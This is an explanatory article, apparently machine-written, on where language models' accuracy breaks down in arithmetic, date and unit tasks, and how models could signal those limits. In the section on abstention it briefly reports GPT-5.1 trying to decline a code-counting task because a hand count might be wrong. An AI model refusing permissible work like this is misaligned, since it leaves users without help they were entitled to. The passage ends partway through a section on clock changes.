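# How language models should signal the limits of their competence within a task

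## What is a competence boundary inside a task's range?

A language model is better at some tasks than at others, and its reliability can also change within a single task, between inputs that look nearly alike. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to multiply pairs of whole numbers and reply with only the integer. The model got every product right when neither number was larger than 126, but it answered 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. The wrong answer looks like the nearly 16,000 correct ones. It is a bare integer of about the right size, and four of its five digits are correct.

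A model's *competence boundary* is the region of a task's inputs where the model, under given conditions, stops being reliable. A *difficulty axis* is a measurable property of the input along which accuracy changes. In Sato's test, it is the larger of the two factors; for a question about dates, it might be how far the date is from today. A *silent error* is a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

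The model couldn't signal any doubt about 127 × 82 because the instruction allowed only a number as the answer. Models that are free to say more can also give wrong answers without warning. In a supplement to their *Nature* paper on the reliability of large models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview working for 50 to 140 seconds on very hard questions and then answering incorrectly, when they could have said that they were unable to solve them. These are anecdotes from the hardest 1% of questions, so they establish that this happens but not how often. In another of their cases, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", so how hard an anagram looks to a person is a poor guide to whether the model will solve it. A property of the input is a useful difficulty axis only if the model's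 own accuracy changes with it.

Locating the boundary also requires a numerical standard for "reliable". Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, define a "reasoning boundary" as the greatest difficulty at which a model's accuracy on a task still reaches a chosen threshold. They use thresholds of 90% and 10%, with a band of partial success between them, and *RBF++* (2025) uses the same thresholds. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the band in multiplication ran from products of about 220,000 to about 2 million. Sato's stricter "zero-error horizon" is the largest size at which the model correctly answers every problem of that size or smaller. The two standards can give very different results. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, but its zero-error horizon was 42.

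The threshold matters even more for long chains of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets t steps right with probability p to the power t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a first approximation. With p at 99%, the model can handle up to 10 steps if the whole chain must be right at least 90% of the time, and up to 68 if half the time is enough.

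A single success is weak evidence of competence by any of these standards. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a question as within a model's ability only if the probability of a correct answer stays above a set minimum, so a lucky guess doesn't qualify.

### Knowing the method and failing to carry it out

When a model gets a long multiplication wrong, the question resembles thousands it has answered correctly and contains everything needed to find the answer. Two better-known kinds of failure look similar from outside but lack one of these features. In the first, the task is wholly foreign to the model, such as a puzzle in an unpublished notation, and the question is visibly strange. In the second, the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning, such as the birthday of an obscure official.

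*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model explained that one lines up the decimal points and compares digit by digit, and it correctly worked through this pair as its example. The boundary here depends on a special case, two decimals with different numbers of digits after the point, rather than on the size of the numbers.

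Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that separated method from execution. They put a dictionary in the prompt that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its value to a running total. The model didn't need to recall any facts or make a plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had the total right less than half the time.

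Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and that written reasoning helped a great deal. Zhang therefore goes too far in concluding that the architecture of these models makes exact computation impossible and that neither scale nor better prompting will fix this. But Zhang's observation still holds, and it matters for signaling limits because a model that checks only whether it knows the method will go ahead even when it can't carry the method out reliably.

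The remedy also differs, since a search engine can supply a missing fact, but the model needs a calculator for a calculation that is too large. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) build their tests around this difference in *To Call or Not to Call*, using web search for questions about people and things and a calculator for tasks such as squaring numbers of up to 40 digits.

### How a model produces a number

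A model writes in *tokens*, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, or a short run of digits. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the step on the longer text. No part of this loop checks a digit against the rules of arithmetic. The same process produces right and wrong digits, which partly explains why the tone stays the same.

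Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, can split the same number differently. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. People group from the right, as in 1,234,567, which lines up the thousands when they add. GPT-5's groups don't line up by place value when a seven-digit number is added to an eight-digit one. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three. Google's Gemini 2.5 models appear to use one token per digit instead, so they can receive the same sum in a different form.

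Long addition starts with the last column and passes carries to the left, but a model writes its answer from left to right. For example, 4445 + 5554 is 9999, while 4446 + 5554 is 10000. The first digit and even the number of digits depend on a carry from the last column, so the model must work out that carry before it writes any of the answer.

*Written reasoning*, or "chain of thought", eases this. The model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. For 23 × 17, it can write 230, then 161, then add them to get 391. Each partial result is then in the text for the model to use in the next step. Sinha and colleagues measured how many values a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

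The model does have to write out the steps, however. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) records a model answering 32 instead of 28 for 4+3+2+1+5+3+4+6 because it tried to add all eight numbers at once rather than one by one. Training also affects how much written steps help. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3 on additions of two, four and six digits. Only the last stage gained significantly from writing out its reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points, and the earlier stages did better when Dalton gave them the last stage's reasoning in place of their own. This evidence is limited, because the difference in gain between the first and last stages was not itself significant, and the comparison excluded replies that never ended.

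In a *tool call*, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as 127*82. Software outside the model runs the calculation and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. *Tool handoff* means passing a computation to a calculator, code interpreter or library this way instead of doing it unaided. *Tool necessity* is whether a given model needs a tool to solve a given input reliably. Wu and colleagues point out that necessity depends only on the model and the task, while the benefit of a call also depends on the tool. Even with a perfect calculator, the model must write the correct expression and read the result correctly. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it still got some sums wrong, either because it did not use the code or because it miscopied the output.

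### The boundary moves with the set-up

A competence boundary depends on the model, its prompt, its reasoning budget (the amount of text it may write before answering) and its tools. Changing the prompt alone can move the boundary a lot. Sato measured the zero-error horizon for multiplication with five wordings of the same request. It ranged from 26 to 43 for Qwen2.5-14B but hardly changed for the 7B version. When safety is at stake, Sato advises measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result.

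Tools extend the boundary but don't remove it. Chen and colleagues treat the boundary for a word problem as a weighted harmonic average of two limits, one on calculation and one on planning the steps, so the lower limit dominates. A calculator pushes the calculation limit towards infinity, which leaves the combined boundary dependent on planning alone. On their benchmark, tools raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 57% to about 72%. The remaining errors are roughly what the formula would predict.

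New models also move the boundary quickly, so a published boundary describes one set-up at the time it was tested. An informal check, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), found in May 2025 that none of the models it tried could multiply two particular nine-digit numbers. That result may be unreliable, because the grading script had rounded the correct answer. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right.

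### Why average calibration can hide a boundary

A model can attach a *stated confidence* to its answer, either a probability or words such as "almost certainly". *Calibration* means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A *slice* is a subset of test inputs that share a property, such as all 12-digit additions.

Suppose a model answers a test of 1,000 sums, 800 short and 200 long. It gets all the short ones and 40 of the long ones right, so its accuracy is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. It also states 84% confidence in every answer.

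| Slice | Share of test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sums | 80% | 100% | 84% | 16 points too low |
| Long sums | 20% | 20% | 84% | 64 points too high |
| All sums | 100% | 84% | 84% | none |

By the definition above, this model is perfectly calibrated. Its stated confidence of 84% is too low for short sums and far too high for long ones, but the errors cancel because short sums are four times as numerous and the error on them is a quarter of the size. The figure doesn't help a user judge a particular answer. A model that stated 100% on short sums and 20% on long ones would be just as well calibrated overall, and its user would know which answers to check. Calibration therefore needs to be measured separately for each slice of the task.

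*Abstention* means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *LLMs do not understand numbers* (2025) reports a case in which GPT-5.1, asked to count the functions and imports in a long piece of code, tried to decline on the grounds that a count by hand might be wrong. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that a model answers. If the model in the example abstains on every long sum, coverage falls to 80% and accuracy on the remaining answers rises to 100%, but the model withholds 40 correct answers. If it abstains on a random fifth of the test, coverage is again 80% and accuracy stays, on average, at 84%. Abstention therefore helps only when the model abstains on inputs beyond its competence boundary, and a constant confidence of 84% doesn't distinguish those inputs from the rest.

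### Why arithmetic, dates and units make good evidence

Finding a boundary requires knowing which answers are wrong and being able to make the task harder a little at a time. Wrong answers are harder to identify in translation or summarization, where many versions are acceptable, than in arithmetic. As Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, the sum 2342342 + 3442342 has exactly one correct answer, and a short program can compute it. Their tests vary only the length of the problem.

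Addition also has an advantage that Dalton uses, which is that every intermediate digit and carry is known, so a researcher can see where a calculation went wrong. By contrast, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that word problems mix language understanding, planning and calculation, so a wrong answer could come from any of the three.

Date and unit problems also have exact answers, but their rules have exceptions. The day after 28 February is the 29th in 2096 but 1 March in 2100, because century years have no leap day unless they are divisible by 400. Converting metres to feet takes one multiplication, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires adding 32. An experimenter can move a date one day further away or add one conversion to a chain, and separately test whether accuracy drops at the exceptions.

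A result on 12-digit sums does not by itself carry over to contracts or diagnoses, where nobody can raise the difficulty by exactly one step and graders may disagree about the answer. People seldom ask a model only to multiply numbers, but, as Sato points out, multiplication comes up within larger problems, and a wrong product there can pass unnoticed into the conclusion.

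## Where does arithmetic accuracy break down, and what shape does the boundary have?

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a test of the simplest case, adding two whole numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length and asked each model for the sum, telling it to write just the answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and three Google models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open Gemma 3 27B. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro while allowing it to execute code.

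Because of the instruction, the replies contained no written working. But some models produce *hidden reasoning*, text that they write before the reply and that the user doesn't see. Bie and colleagues do not state how much hidden reasoning each model could use, which makes their figures hard to compare with later ones.

All six models lost accuracy as the numbers grew, though a model sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. Most models were already making errors at 20 digits, and bigger models generally did better. Formatting explains few of these errors, because the graders ignored commas and accepted a reply if any number in it was the right sum.

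Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code avoided a large drop in accuracy, usually by writing a short Python script. It sometimes skipped the code or miscopied the script's output.

### Misaligned numbers and wrong carries

Most of the errors look like one of two mistakes that people make on paper. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as a misalignment if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

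A *close carry* is a column that adds up to 9 or 10, counting any carry into it. A model makes a close carry error when it carries a 1 out of a column of 9 or fails to carry out of a column of 10. It might answer 39 for 10 + 19, or 20 for 11 + 19.

| Model | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries | Digits per token | Usual shift in a misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
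| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | in either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Close carries were the main problem for Claude Opus 4.1, and misalignments were the main problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. A misalignment can make nearly every digit wrong, and a user might notice that the sum is too long. A close carry error is much harder to spot because it usually leaves most of the digits correct.

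The usual shift matches the number of digits per token, which suggests that tokenization plays a part. GPT-5's advantage at lengths divisible by three, which was clearest for long numbers, suggests the same. Both numbers in a problem had the same length, so their three-digit groups always lined up, but the size of the last token varied with the length. A 12-digit number fills four tokens exactly, while a 13-digit number ends in a one-digit token. Bie and colleagues suggest that such mixed token lengths make misalignment more likely. In their data, misalignments rose and fell with a period of three digits in all three models with three-digit tokens, and in none of the others.

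Reading digits one at a time is no cure, however. The models that do so made more misalignment errors overall.

### Carry errors as coin flips

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close carry errors. They assume that a language model errs at each close carry independently, with the same small probability ε, and makes no other errors. The probability that it gets a sum with n close carries right is then (1 − ε)^n.

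About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so longer sums have more of them. If a model gets each close carry wrong 1% of the time, it will get a 20-digit sum, with about four close carries, right 96% of the time, and a 100-digit sum, with about 20, right 82% of the time. Accuracy falls steadily as sums get longer, with no sharp cutoff.

To test this, they used sums with exactly 15 close carries. Such sums are typically about 75 digits long. They set ε to match each model's error rate and counted how many close carries the model handled correctly before its first mistake. The counts matched the prediction closely for Gemma 3 27B and less closely for some other models. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

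*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a reason the errors gather at these columns. In its "noisy quantization" model, the network forms a noisy estimate of a *carry potential* and rounds it down to get the carry. The potential is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For 4445 + 5554, the potential in front of the first digit is 0.9999, which rounds down to 0. For 4446 + 5554, it is exactly 1.

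Noise causes errors only when the potential is near a whole number. Let δ be the fractional part of the potential, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Q(z) the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The error rate is then Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ). When σ is 0.05, a potential of 0.95 gives the wrong carry about 16% of the time, and a potential of 0.8 only about 3 times in 100,000. Columns that add up to 9 or 10 are those with a potential between 0.9 and 1.1, so both models place the errors in the same columns.

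Both describe random digits better than patterned ones. The sum 9999 + 1 has a close carry in every column, so the coin-flip model would rank it among the hardest four-digit sums. But in Dalton's tests of Olmo-3, with and without written reasoning, sums with a carry through every column were the easiest group, at 97% to 100% correct. The hardest group, at 66% to 74%, had digits that suggest carries without forming a long chain. Sums like 9999 + 1 may have appeared in a model's training data. It was the only four-digit sum in the test that Dalton also found in Olmo-3's public post-training data.

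### The zero-error horizon

Sato's zero-error horizon is the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes, so it shows where errors begin, which average accuracy on random sums doesn't. Sato fixes the prompt and has the model always choose its most probable token. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication is 126, meaning that it got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 products correct.

The prompts asked for the answer alone, and the model had no tools. GPT-5.2's horizon for telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s was only 4, because it got the five-digit string 11000 wrong. Its horizon for checking whether brackets balance was 10. Even GPT-5.2-Thinking, which reasons before it replies, still often accepted an unbalanced string in January 2026.

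Qwen2.5-72B was 98.6% accurate up to 99 × 99 but had a horizon of only 42, which shows that a high average can hide an early failure. The horizon can also mislead users if they take it as the point where the model stops being able to multiply. Products up to 42 × 42 are only 18% of the test, and the model was still right about 98% of the time on the rest.

The horizon is also unstable. Qwen2.5-32B made 140 errors on the same test, one fewer than the larger model, and had a horizon of 33. Rewording the prompt raised its horizon to 46. In Sato's example, a model has a horizon of 100, but a slightly altered copy makes one mistake at size 10 and so has a horizon of 9.

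Sato argues that an alarm should be this sensitive, which is reasonable for a safety check. The horizon is less useful for deciding when to use a calculator. There are 253 products whose larger factor is 127, and GPT-5.2's horizon would be 126 whether it got one of them wrong or all of them.

Some early errors probably come from patchy memorization. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 42 for 1 × 21. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on a product had a correlation of 0.27 with how often that product appears in a large collection of web text. In the 72B model the correlation was only 0.04, and 90% of the errors were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, as if the model had slipped in a long multiplication. Sato interprets this as a shift from recalling products to calculating them. The evidence is indirect, but such a shift would explain why small models fail at scattered, easy-looking problems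 while larger ones fail more often on problems with carries.

### Why multiplication is harder than addition

When a model adds two numbers, each digit of the answer depends on two digits and a carry that is never more than 1. A digit of a product can depend on many more digits. If the digits of the two factors, numbered from the right, are a₀, a₁, a₂, … and b₀, b₁, b₂, …, then the total for column k is the sum of every aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1. The last digit of that total is digit k of the answer, and the rest is the next carry.

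When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the ones column contains one digit product. The thousands column contains four, and the carry into it depends on six more. The carries are larger too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gives the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column adds up to 170 and so carries 17.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer network did no better. Another two-layer network got 100% right after training that began with the intermediate steps written out and removed some of them in each round until only the question and answer were left. Neither two-layer network wrote out any steps when tested, so the successful one had learned to do them internally.

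Bai and colleagues then traced how the successful network multiplied. Its first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the ones it needs for each digit of the answer. The failing network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third lowest, and never learned the four in between. When the researchers also trained a network to predict the running total in each column, it learned to multiply without seeing worked steps. So a transformer can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but ordinary training doesn't lead it to a method that works.

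*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication links distant digits only because we write numbers in a single line. If the digit products sit in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good argument against calling multiplication intrinsically hard for neural networks, but it doesn't help a language model that receives the problem as a line of text.

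The format of that line can still matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format builds an explicit internal representation of the carry. But the model needs training in the format. When Dalton gave the finished Olmo-3 addition problems with separators between the digits, it got 56% right, compared with 86% in ordinary notation. The two sets contained different sums, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

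Written steps help only if each one is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that added two numbers almost perfectly but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, it split the factors and correctly wrote that 900 × 40 is 36000. The format then required it to add all the partial products in one step, where it usually failed.

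Since long multiplication ends in an addition, noisy carries might explain its errors as well. Bolton and colleagues tested this on 16,991 products with five small models that had to answer without any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy-carry model fitted the errors on two-digit products worse than a flat line did. Products with more carries were still harder, but the errors didn't cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number.

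Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7% of them had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one. The parity pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so we can conclude little from it about multiplication errors in general. The size of the errors matters more in practice. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were on average only 1.1% away from the right ones, so a user who checked them with a rough estimate would miss most of the errors.

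### How quickly accuracy falls

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures difficulty by *arithmetic load*, the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of non-zero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. The load of 400 × 300 is only 6 × 2 = 12, although it has more digits. The study fitted a curve for each model that predicts accuracy from load, and the fitted curves give these accuracies for factors without zeros:

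| Length of the factors | Load | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 digits | 36 | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 and 4 digits | 49 | 64% | 92% | 96% |
| 4 and 4 digits | 64 | 21% | 72% | 68% |
| 4 and 5 digits | 81 | 3% | 34% | 12% |
| 5 and 5 digits | 100 | under 1% | 8% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 is the most accurate of the three on short factors, but its accuracy falls so fast that Qwen3-VL-235B overtakes it at four digits, so their ranking depends on factor length. The curves are approximate, and load explains well under half of the variation for Qwen3-VL-235B.

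The way a problem is written also shifts the curve. Grok 4.20's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 70 for numerals in text and about 51 for number words in an image.

This comparison doesn't hold the amount of reasoning constant. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced at least ten times as much text as the other models and made no errors up to a load of 100. Its accuracy began to drop only at a load of about 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers.

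Accuracy can also collapse abruptly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), seven models worked step by step through sums of single-digit products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven made no errors with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. The paper calls this an architectural limit that no increase in size can overcome. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000 values in one reply. The seven models are also fairly old, and include GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3 8B.

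### What post-training changes

A developer can shift the accuracy curve without changing a model's size or architecture. The three versions of Olmo-3 that Dalton compared differ only in how much post-training they had. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant in three stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally is rewarded for answers that a program can verify as correct.

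All three versions scored between 97.7% and 99.6% on two-digit sums, but 68.2%, 60.4% and 72.8% on six-digit sums. A test with only short sums would have missed both the drop in the second version and the rise in the third. These figures combine prompts for the answer alone with prompts for written reasoning.

The scores also leave out replies that ran past 2,048 tokens without ending, which makes the finished model look more accurate than it is. It completed both of its replies on only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems, against 127 for the first-stage version. If unfinished replies counted as failures, the finished model would score at most about 54% on six-digit sums, and the first-stage version about 68%. Which version is better depends on what the user needs, because an unfinished reply is useless but, unlike a wrong answer, the user can see that it failed.

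Training also ties a model to familiar formats. When Dalton asked for the digits in reverse order, the finished model's accuracy was 57%, compared with 86% for the usual order, although writing a sum from right to left should be easier because the carries move in that direction. Here too, the two sets contained different sums.

### How far the boundary has moved

Patil and colleagues cite Dziri and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and 4% of four-digit ones, but don't say whether the model could write out its working. The perfect scores in the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math* are much higher, but *LLM Mental Math* doesn't state a reasoning setting either, and its test repeats the same seven problems five times.

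The newest results are in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which tested the leading models on 31 October 2026. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 at each length. The table below shows the number of correct answers out of 20 for models that could reason at length before answering, up to a total of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 15 digits | Products, 20 digits |
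|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

The top three models got all 120 of their products right, so a true error rate above about 2.5% is unlikely, at least for this mix of lengths. A perfect score at one length is weaker evidence, since 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. For the same reason, GPT-6.1 Sol's slightly better score on 1,000-digit sums than on 300-digit ones is not evidence that it adds longer numbers more accurately.

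The kind of failure matters as much as the number, because a model that runs out of tokens at least leaves a visible sign of trouble. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven errors between them, and all seven were silent, meaning that the model finished well within the token limit but gave a sum with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors came from running out of tokens, as did most of the open models' errors. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, with wrong answers making up 46 of its 64 failures.

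Reasoning can make a model less accurate. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 of the 220 problems without reasoning and only 3 with it. When it reasoned, it used up its whole token budget on every problem it failed.

Mohsenvand didn't test the three leading models with reasoning switched off, so their scores don't show how they would do under Sato's conditions, where GPT-5.2 failed at 127 × 82. An application that switches reasoning off to save time or money could still get wrong answers for short numbers.

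Testing of this kind also cannot show that the boundary has disappeared. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length if each step of a calculation can draw on all earlier steps, as in written reasoning. The proof constructs models that pass every test up to a chosen length and fail on longer problems.

The Sketchpad system avoids this by showing a small model only three cells of a worksheet at a time. Only 2,446 such views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check them all. The resulting guarantee also depends on an ordinary program that moves the view and writes down the digits, which makes the system closer to a calculator than to a model working unaided.

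### Why a fixed digit limit fails

If a developer told every model to calculate unaided up to 20 digits and use a tool beyond that, GPT-6.1 Sol would use a tool for 100-digit sums that it gets right almost every time without one. GLM-5.3 would calculate 20-digit products unaided, although it got only 2 out of 20 right, and GPT-5.2, when asked for an immediate answer, would calculate 127 × 82 unaided.

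Separate limits for each model, operation and reasoning setting would be better, but each would still put a sharp cutoff on a gradual decline in accuracy. GPT-5.4's fitted accuracy on multiplication drops from 96% to 12% when each factor gains one digit, and the right place for the limit depends on how serious an error would be. No single limit can be right for GPT-5's long additions, because a 60-digit sum tends to be more likely to be correct than a 59-digit one. A developer needs the whole accuracy curve, measured on the model and set-up that people will use.

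## Do dates and unit conversions have the same kind of boundary?

For addition and multiplication, the length of the numbers is a fairly good guide to whether a model will get the answer right. Date and unit questions usually involve smaller numbers but more rules. To add 250 days to a date, a model has to use the right length for each month and account for leap years. To convert 330 centimetres to metres, it has to use the right conversion factor, 100, and divide by it rather than multiply. A model can therefore fail on these questions even when the arithmetic is easy.

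The difficulty of a date question depends on at least three things: the length of the interval, special rules such as leap years and clock changes, and how far the dates are from those common in training data.

### Longer intervals

In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025) gave 13 models a date and time and asked for the date 250 days later. They asked 100 questions with each of nine prompts. Some prompts gave a plain instruction, and others added examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

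| Model | Accuracy with its worst prompt | Accuracy with its best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 24% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 30% |

A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave examples raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 68% to 95% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 100% to 71%. The years ranged from 1000 to 9999, so some of the difficulty may come from unfamiliar dates.

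Wrong answers were usually more than 100 days off. A user could catch many of these errors, because 250 days is a little over eight months and it's easy to count eight months ahead.

A model that can add 250 days to a date may still fail when the addition is part of a larger question. Gaere and von Wangenheim also asked models whether someone who starts preparing on one date and needs 250 days will be ready by a second date. GPT-5 answered between 60% and 86% of these questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 got at least 98% right when it was asked to reason step by step, but at most 62% otherwise.

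To see how the interval affects learning, they fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on examples of this one task. They varied the range of days to add and the number of training examples.

| Days to add | 5,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 500,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 84.8% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 100 | 15.1% | 87.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 84.9% | 93.5% |
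| 1 to 10,000 | 0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 12.3% |

The model seems to have learned to add each interval largely separately. In the table, its accuracy is between 85% and 88% with 5,000 examples for 10 possible intervals, 50,000 for 100, or 500,000 for 1,000, which is about 500 examples per interval each time. A model that had learned to add any number of days shouldn't need ten times as much data for ten times as many intervals. Gaere and von Wangenheim conclude instead that the model learned addition itself, because it could learn to add any number of days within a limited range, and moving the range to higher numbers didn't affect its performance.

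Moving the range to higher numbers sometimes affected accuracy too. With a million examples, the model reached 93.5% on intervals of 1 to 1,000 days but only 20% on intervals of 1,001 to 2,000 days. These figures come from single runs, and some of the results for the widest ranges are erratic.

The wording of an interval can matter more than its length. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) asked for the date 10 years and 21 days after 26 February 1068, and then for the date 3,674 days after it. Both answers are 19 March 1078. Qwen3-235B got 95.5% of the first kind of question right without extended reasoning and 97.6% with it. When the same intervals were given in days, its scores were 32.2% and 52.5%. Doubling the number of days lowered them to 14.6% and 47.8%.

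In the first version, the model can add ten to the year and count 21 days, but in the second it has to account for the three leap days in the interval. The length of an interval is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the tester also fixes how the interval is expressed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a limit on what the model can represent, which more reasoning can't overcome. But the much smaller Qwen3-4B, from the same family, got 59.7% of the day-count questions right when it reasoned. Some answers marked wrong may also have been right under a different calendar. In 1068 Europe still used the Julian calendar, which, unlike the modern Gregorian calendar, treats years such as 1100 as leap years.

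### An addition across 29 February

Suppose a model has to add 250 days to 10 January 2028. It can use up the days month by month:

| Step | Days used | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| To 31 January | 21 | 229 |
| February | 29 | 200 |
| March | 31 | 169 |
| April | 30 | 139 |
| May | 31 | 108 |
| June | 30 | 78 |
| July | 31 | 47 |
| August | 31 | 16 |

The answer is 16 September 2028. If the model counts 28 days in February, it will have 17 days left at the end of August and answer 17 September, which doesn't look wrong, even if every subtraction is correct. If the starting date is 10 January 2100, 17 September is the right answer, because 2100 isn't a leap year. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year would answer 16 September.

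An average score can easily hide this kind of error. If the starting dates are random, about 17% of 250-day intervals include a 29 February, so a model that never counted a leap day could get about 83% of the questions right. Only about one interval in 200 includes the end of February in a year like 2100, which is divisible by four but has no leap day, so a set of 100 questions may well not test that exception.

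The typical errors in PRIMETIME are much larger than one day, so missed leap days probably don't explain most of them. Missed leap days are still a concern, because a user is much less likely to notice a one-day error than a larger one.

### Clock changes and new eras

Some rules apply for only an hour or two a year. On the night when clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 am can be 3:00 am. When they go back, the same clock time occurs twice. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests such cases. It also covers time zones like Kathmandu's (5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC), trips across the date line, and weeks numbered as part of one year that include days from another.

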